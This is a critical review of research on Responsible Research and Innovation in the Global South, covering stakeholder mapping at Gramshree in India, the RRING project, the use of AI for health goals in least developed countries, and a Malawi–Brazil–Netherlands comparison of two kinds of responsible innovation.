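In *Stakeholder Engagement and Responsible Research & Innovation in promoting Sustainable Development*, Wakunuma and Jiya (2019) looked at how technology could help women at Gramshree, a non-governmental organisation in Ahmedabad, India. The women earn an income by making clothes, accessories and homeware by hand. Gramshree is also a refuge for women who have suffered abuse or lost their husbands. Its coordinators saw social media as a way to advertise the products, while the women mostly used mobile phones to keep in touch with friends and family.

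Wakunuma and Jiya drew a "rich picture", a diagram of the people involved in a situation and the roles they play. They sorted the stakeholders into groups and ranked each group by its interest in using ICT at Gramshree and its influence over whether that happened. A manager could use this ranking to decide whom to involve. For example, if the women cared about online sales but had little influence over them, the manager might train some of them to run the social media account.

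The map is weak evidence. Wakunuma and Jiya based it on observation and informal conversations but don't say how many people they spoke to, and they describe the rankings as conjecture. The estimates of influence reflect the views of researchers and coordinators, which is awkward in a paper about women's empowerment. The article lists benefits of engagement, such as shared knowledge and greater legitimacy, but takes them from earlier literature and gives no figures on the women's sales or incomes. The article is better read as describing a way to plan engagement than as showing that engagement empowered the women.

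Its argument about RRI is more useful. Another EU project, RRI-Practice, had held workshops in 12 countries and found that few participants knew the term, though participants generally liked the idea after discussing it. Wakunuma and Jiya suggest that the organisers may have been wrong to introduce RRI as a European import. They would rather start by asking how people in each country already practise and define responsible innovation. The answers could change the concept. In India, for instance, RRI-Practice proposed replacing the European Commission's "key" of gender equality with a broader idea of equity.

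### RRING

The 2019 article introduced the work of RRING (Responsible Research and Innovation Networked Globally), the EU project that also produced the data for the 2021 paper. RRING ran from 2018 to 2021 with a budget of just under €3 million, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *RRING and GRRIP*. CORDIS lists 22 participants besides the coordinator in Cork, Ireland.

The partners wanted to create a worldwide network and a free knowledge base on RRI so that regions could learn from one another. They ruled out a single global framework imposed from above and used the SDGs as common ground instead. This fits the criticism of importing European ideas, though RRI is itself a European concept.

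CORDIS's *Responsible Research and Innovation Networked Globally*, the project's official summary, reports that the partners published the knowledge base, made recommendations for five world regions and launched the network in April 2021. Most of the benefits it describes are expected future benefits. For example, it calls the network "self-sustaining" but also says the partners were still working on a business model for it.

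### Health as a priority in the least developed countries

In *Socio-Ethical Implications of Using AI in Accelerating SDG3 in Least Developed Countries* (2020), Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu asked which SDG these countries prioritise and what might happen if they used AI to pursue it. This account relies on the paper's abstract, which gives the method and main result but not the detailed analysis.

Wakunuma and colleagues started with a list of countries eligible for development aid, maintained by a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The list included 32 least developed countries (LDCs) in Africa. They combined it with the "SDG selector", a tool from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, to identify priority goals. SDG3, the health goal, came up most often, which they took to suggest that health is a priority for these countries.

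"Most often" could mean all 32 countries or, for example, only 10, if the other 22 were spread across several of the other 16 goals. The priority also came from a consulting firm's tool, and a health ministry or a group of patients might have chosen a different one.

The next step was a SWOT analysis, a standard planning exercise that lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. It was meant to identify the social and ethical implications of using AI to advance the goals in these countries. Suppose a rural clinic is considering software that reads chest X-rays. A strength might be that it works without a radiologist, and a weakness that its developers trained it on patients elsewhere. A national plan to connect clinics to the internet would be an opportunity, while a donor who might stop paying for the software would be a threat. A SWOT analysis helps people notice problems, but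 it doesn't measure how likely or serious they are.

### Would AI meet the need?

These countries need better health, as their shared priority shows, but AI won't necessarily provide it. People may be in poor health because they have too few nurses, medicines and clinics, and software can't replace most of these. Clinics with unreliable electricity or poor records may also find AI hard to use. Anyone arguing for AI would need to compare it with what else the same money could buy.

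The World Bank's *Harnessing AI to advance efficient and equitable health care in Sub-Saharan Africa*, written shortly after a December 2025 health forum, estimates that universal health coverage costs about $60 per person in low-income countries. Median funding in 2024, including donor support outside government budgets, was about $17 per person. If AI made that money go 20% further, it would buy about $20 worth of care, or about a third of the cost of universal coverage. Donor funding is also falling, and domestic spending isn't rising fast enough to compensate.

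AI can still be worth using for specific jobs. In Zambia, some health facilities receive money according to their results, so somebody has to check what they report. Researchers used machine learning to predict which facilities most needed an audit. The World Bank reports that the predictions were 88% accurate and cut the cost of checking by about two-thirds compared with choosing facilities at random. Patients would benefit if the health system spent the savings on care.

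The World Bank's conditions for wider use are digital infrastructure, good data, trained staff and responsible use. Alaran, Lawal and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence in African health space*, also mention infrastructure but put more emphasis on equity, patients' autonomy and strict protection of health data. (Their co-author Mustapha Husseini Jiya is a different person from Tilimbe Jiya.) These conditions vary between countries and even between clinics, so a country's place on the LDC list is a poor guide to whether a particular AI system would work there.

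### Malawi, Brazil and the Netherlands

In their 2021 paper, Wakunuma and colleagues returned to the question of whether RRI makes sense outside Europe. They asked how RRI could include both the "Global North" (countries with developed economies) and the "Global South" (those with developing or emerging ones). The six authors compared three countries chosen for their differences, with Malawi representing the South, the Netherlands the North, and Brazil in between.

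| Indicator | Malawi | Brazil | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development staff per million people | 258 | 2,368 | 11,207 |
| Patents granted per million people | 1.1 | 34.6 | 135.3 |
| GDP per person (US dollars) | 300 | 8,650 | 45,638 |
| Inequality (Gini index; higher means less equal) | 54.0 | 51.3 | 29.3 |
| Government effectiveness (higher is better) | 50 | 51 | 98 |

The authors used policy documents, descriptions of local projects and interviews from RRING. They report 16 interviews in total, but their country figures (eight in Brazil, four in the Netherlands and five in Malawi) add up to 17. The figure for Brazil is probably a mistake, because their breakdown by type of interviewee lists only seven there, which would make the total 16.

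Interviewees didn't need to know what RRI was. The researchers asked them how they dealt with major social problems and involved other people in their work. This was sensible because participants in Jiya's earlier studies had struggled with questions about "responsibility". The researchers then compared their interpretations and drew on their own experience of research in the three countries.

The selection of interviewees is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The five people interviewed in Malawi were a researcher, three people from industry and one from an NGO. The paper says that the interviews included citizens, but the breakdown has no such category. The paper emphasises community-led innovation, so its failure to show that any community members took part is a serious weakness. Jiya was probably not the main interviewer in Malawi, since RRING's *State of the Art of RRI in the Five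 UNESCO World Regions* (2021) credits Bryan Mthiko of Bintel Analytics with leading the interviews there.

### Two kinds of responsible innovation

In the Netherlands, institutions usually initiate responsible innovation. Research funders ask applicants to consider ethics and involve stakeholders, and universities work with companies to turn research into products. One example is PEFerence, an EU-funded consortium that develops plastics from plants. The Dutch chemical company Avantium leads it, and Lego is among the intended users. But the authors found that companies without such funding had made little use of RRI.

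Their Malawian example is BASEflow, a company founded in 2017 to make groundwater supplies more reliable in rural areas. At any given time, about a third of the country's water points don't work. BASEflow helps map every water point in Malawi, trains the people responsible for them, and tests ways to maintain pumps before they break. It also involves households in supporting the water supply, which can give them another source of income. The authors see this as typical of Malawian innovation because it depends on community participation and shared knowledge, including indigenous knowledge.

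Brazil has both patterns. It has research agencies and formal ethics procedures like those in the Netherlands, but large projects in biotechnology and energy have often barely involved the public. Local groups have also set up seed banks and small credit schemes, and some companies work with such groups. The cosmetics firm Natura developed new farming methods with local growers so it could stop buying ingredients from large single-crop farms. In the early 2000s the government also began buying food from local farmers for schools and hospitals, which shows that the state can support community innovation without designing it.

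From these cases, Wakunuma and colleagues distinguish "capital-oriented" from "livelihood-oriented" responsible innovation.

| Feature | Capital-oriented | Livelihood-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Main driver | Capital | Making a living |
| Where it happens | Multinational companies and universities | Communities and social enterprises |
| How it starts | Mostly from policy frameworks | More often from local initiatives |
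| Knowledge | Mostly formal science | More indigenous and other local knowledge |
| Who pushes for it | Official decision-makers | NGOs and other civil society groups |

They place the two types at opposite ends of a continuum, with the Netherlands near one end, Malawi near the other and Brazil in the middle. Someone who looks only for ethics committees and formal consultations will therefore miss much of the responsible innovation in Malawi. A village that redesigns its water system may involve the people affected more fully than a European project with a stakeholder panel, even if nobody in the village has heard of RRI.

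### How well does the continuum work?

The continuum is a useful reminder to look beyond formal procedures, but it combines several differences that don't always go together into a single line. BASEflow, for example, is livelihood-oriented because it works with communities to meet a basic need. But it is also a digital company in a programme funded by the Scottish Government, and it works with Malawi's government. It might be more accurate to place an organisation on separate scales, such as who pays for it, who makes the decisions and whose knowledge it uses.

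The choice of countries also made a continuum easy to find. The authors deliberately picked two very different countries and a third with a mixture of their features, so it isn't surprising that Brazil ended up in the middle. A better test would place many organisations from each country on the continuum. If Dutch energy cooperatives resembled BASEflow more than Avantium, the distinction would be less about North and South than about the type of organisation.

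The authors partly attribute Malawi's lack of formal RRI to its weak institutions. But Brazil scores almost the same on government effectiveness and has well-established public research funding, so Malawi's much lower income and small number of researchers seem at least as important. The authors also suggest that communities have more freedom to set their own agenda when there is no policy, though they accept that good government support would probably help.

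It is harder to say what makes livelihood-oriented innovation responsible. The authors argue that nobody should prescribe RRI's values for the Global South, since countries have different priorities. But without some standard, almost any useful community project could count as responsible. Local participation can be unfair, for example if wealthier families decide where a new well goes. The authors acknowledge that engagement in very unequal places may involve exploitation, but they don't explain how to tell a responsible project from an exploitative one.

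The authors also link northern RRI to individual freedoms such as privacy and autonomy, and contrast these with the strong community ties common in the South. This contrast could be misleading if applied to AI in health care. A patient in a close community may have more reason to keep an HIV diagnosis private, because neighbours could find out. Alaran and colleagues treat privacy and autonomy as important in African health care.

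Wakunuma and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call the study exploratory, the comparisons very broad and the dimensions tentative. They also say that the South is far from homogeneous and don't claim that their three countries represent all others. However, they conclude more confidently that a truly global RRI should be seen as a continuum. The evidence supports this as a suggestion for further research.

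### Later responses

The article by Wakunuma and colleagues has 37 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, according to Wageningen University's record. A citation can be anything from a passing mention to a detailed test of the article's claims.

Zwart, Barbosa Mendes and Blok (2024), in *Epistemic inclusion*, cite the 2021 paper for the point that different motivations and structures may drive RRI in different regions. They argue that researchers should treat practical and indigenous knowledge as more than an occasional supplement to science. They also expect real participation to expose conflict, which the continuum largely leaves out. Their paper develops the 2021 paper's ideas but is not an independent assessment of them, because Vincent Blok co-wrote both papers and has worked on RRING.

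Two other papers help to judge the argument, although neither appears to reply to it directly. *Responsible innovation goes south* (2024) makes a similar criticism based on India, where a fixation on Europe led people to disengage from responsible innovation and dismiss it as "business-as-usual". This supports the concern about imported concepts that Wakunuma and Jiya raised in 2019.

Wiarda and Doorn (2023), in *Responsible innovation and societal challenges*, are more cautious about local solutions. They accept that local people often understand a problem best, but point out that one region's actions can affect others and that small projects may lack the resources for large problems. For example, a village could agree on a new borehole after careful discussion and still lower the water table for the next village. Wiarda and Doorn therefore recommend combining local participation with coordination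 on a larger scale. In Malawi, this could mean using a national map of water points to check how one community's plans would affect its neighbours.
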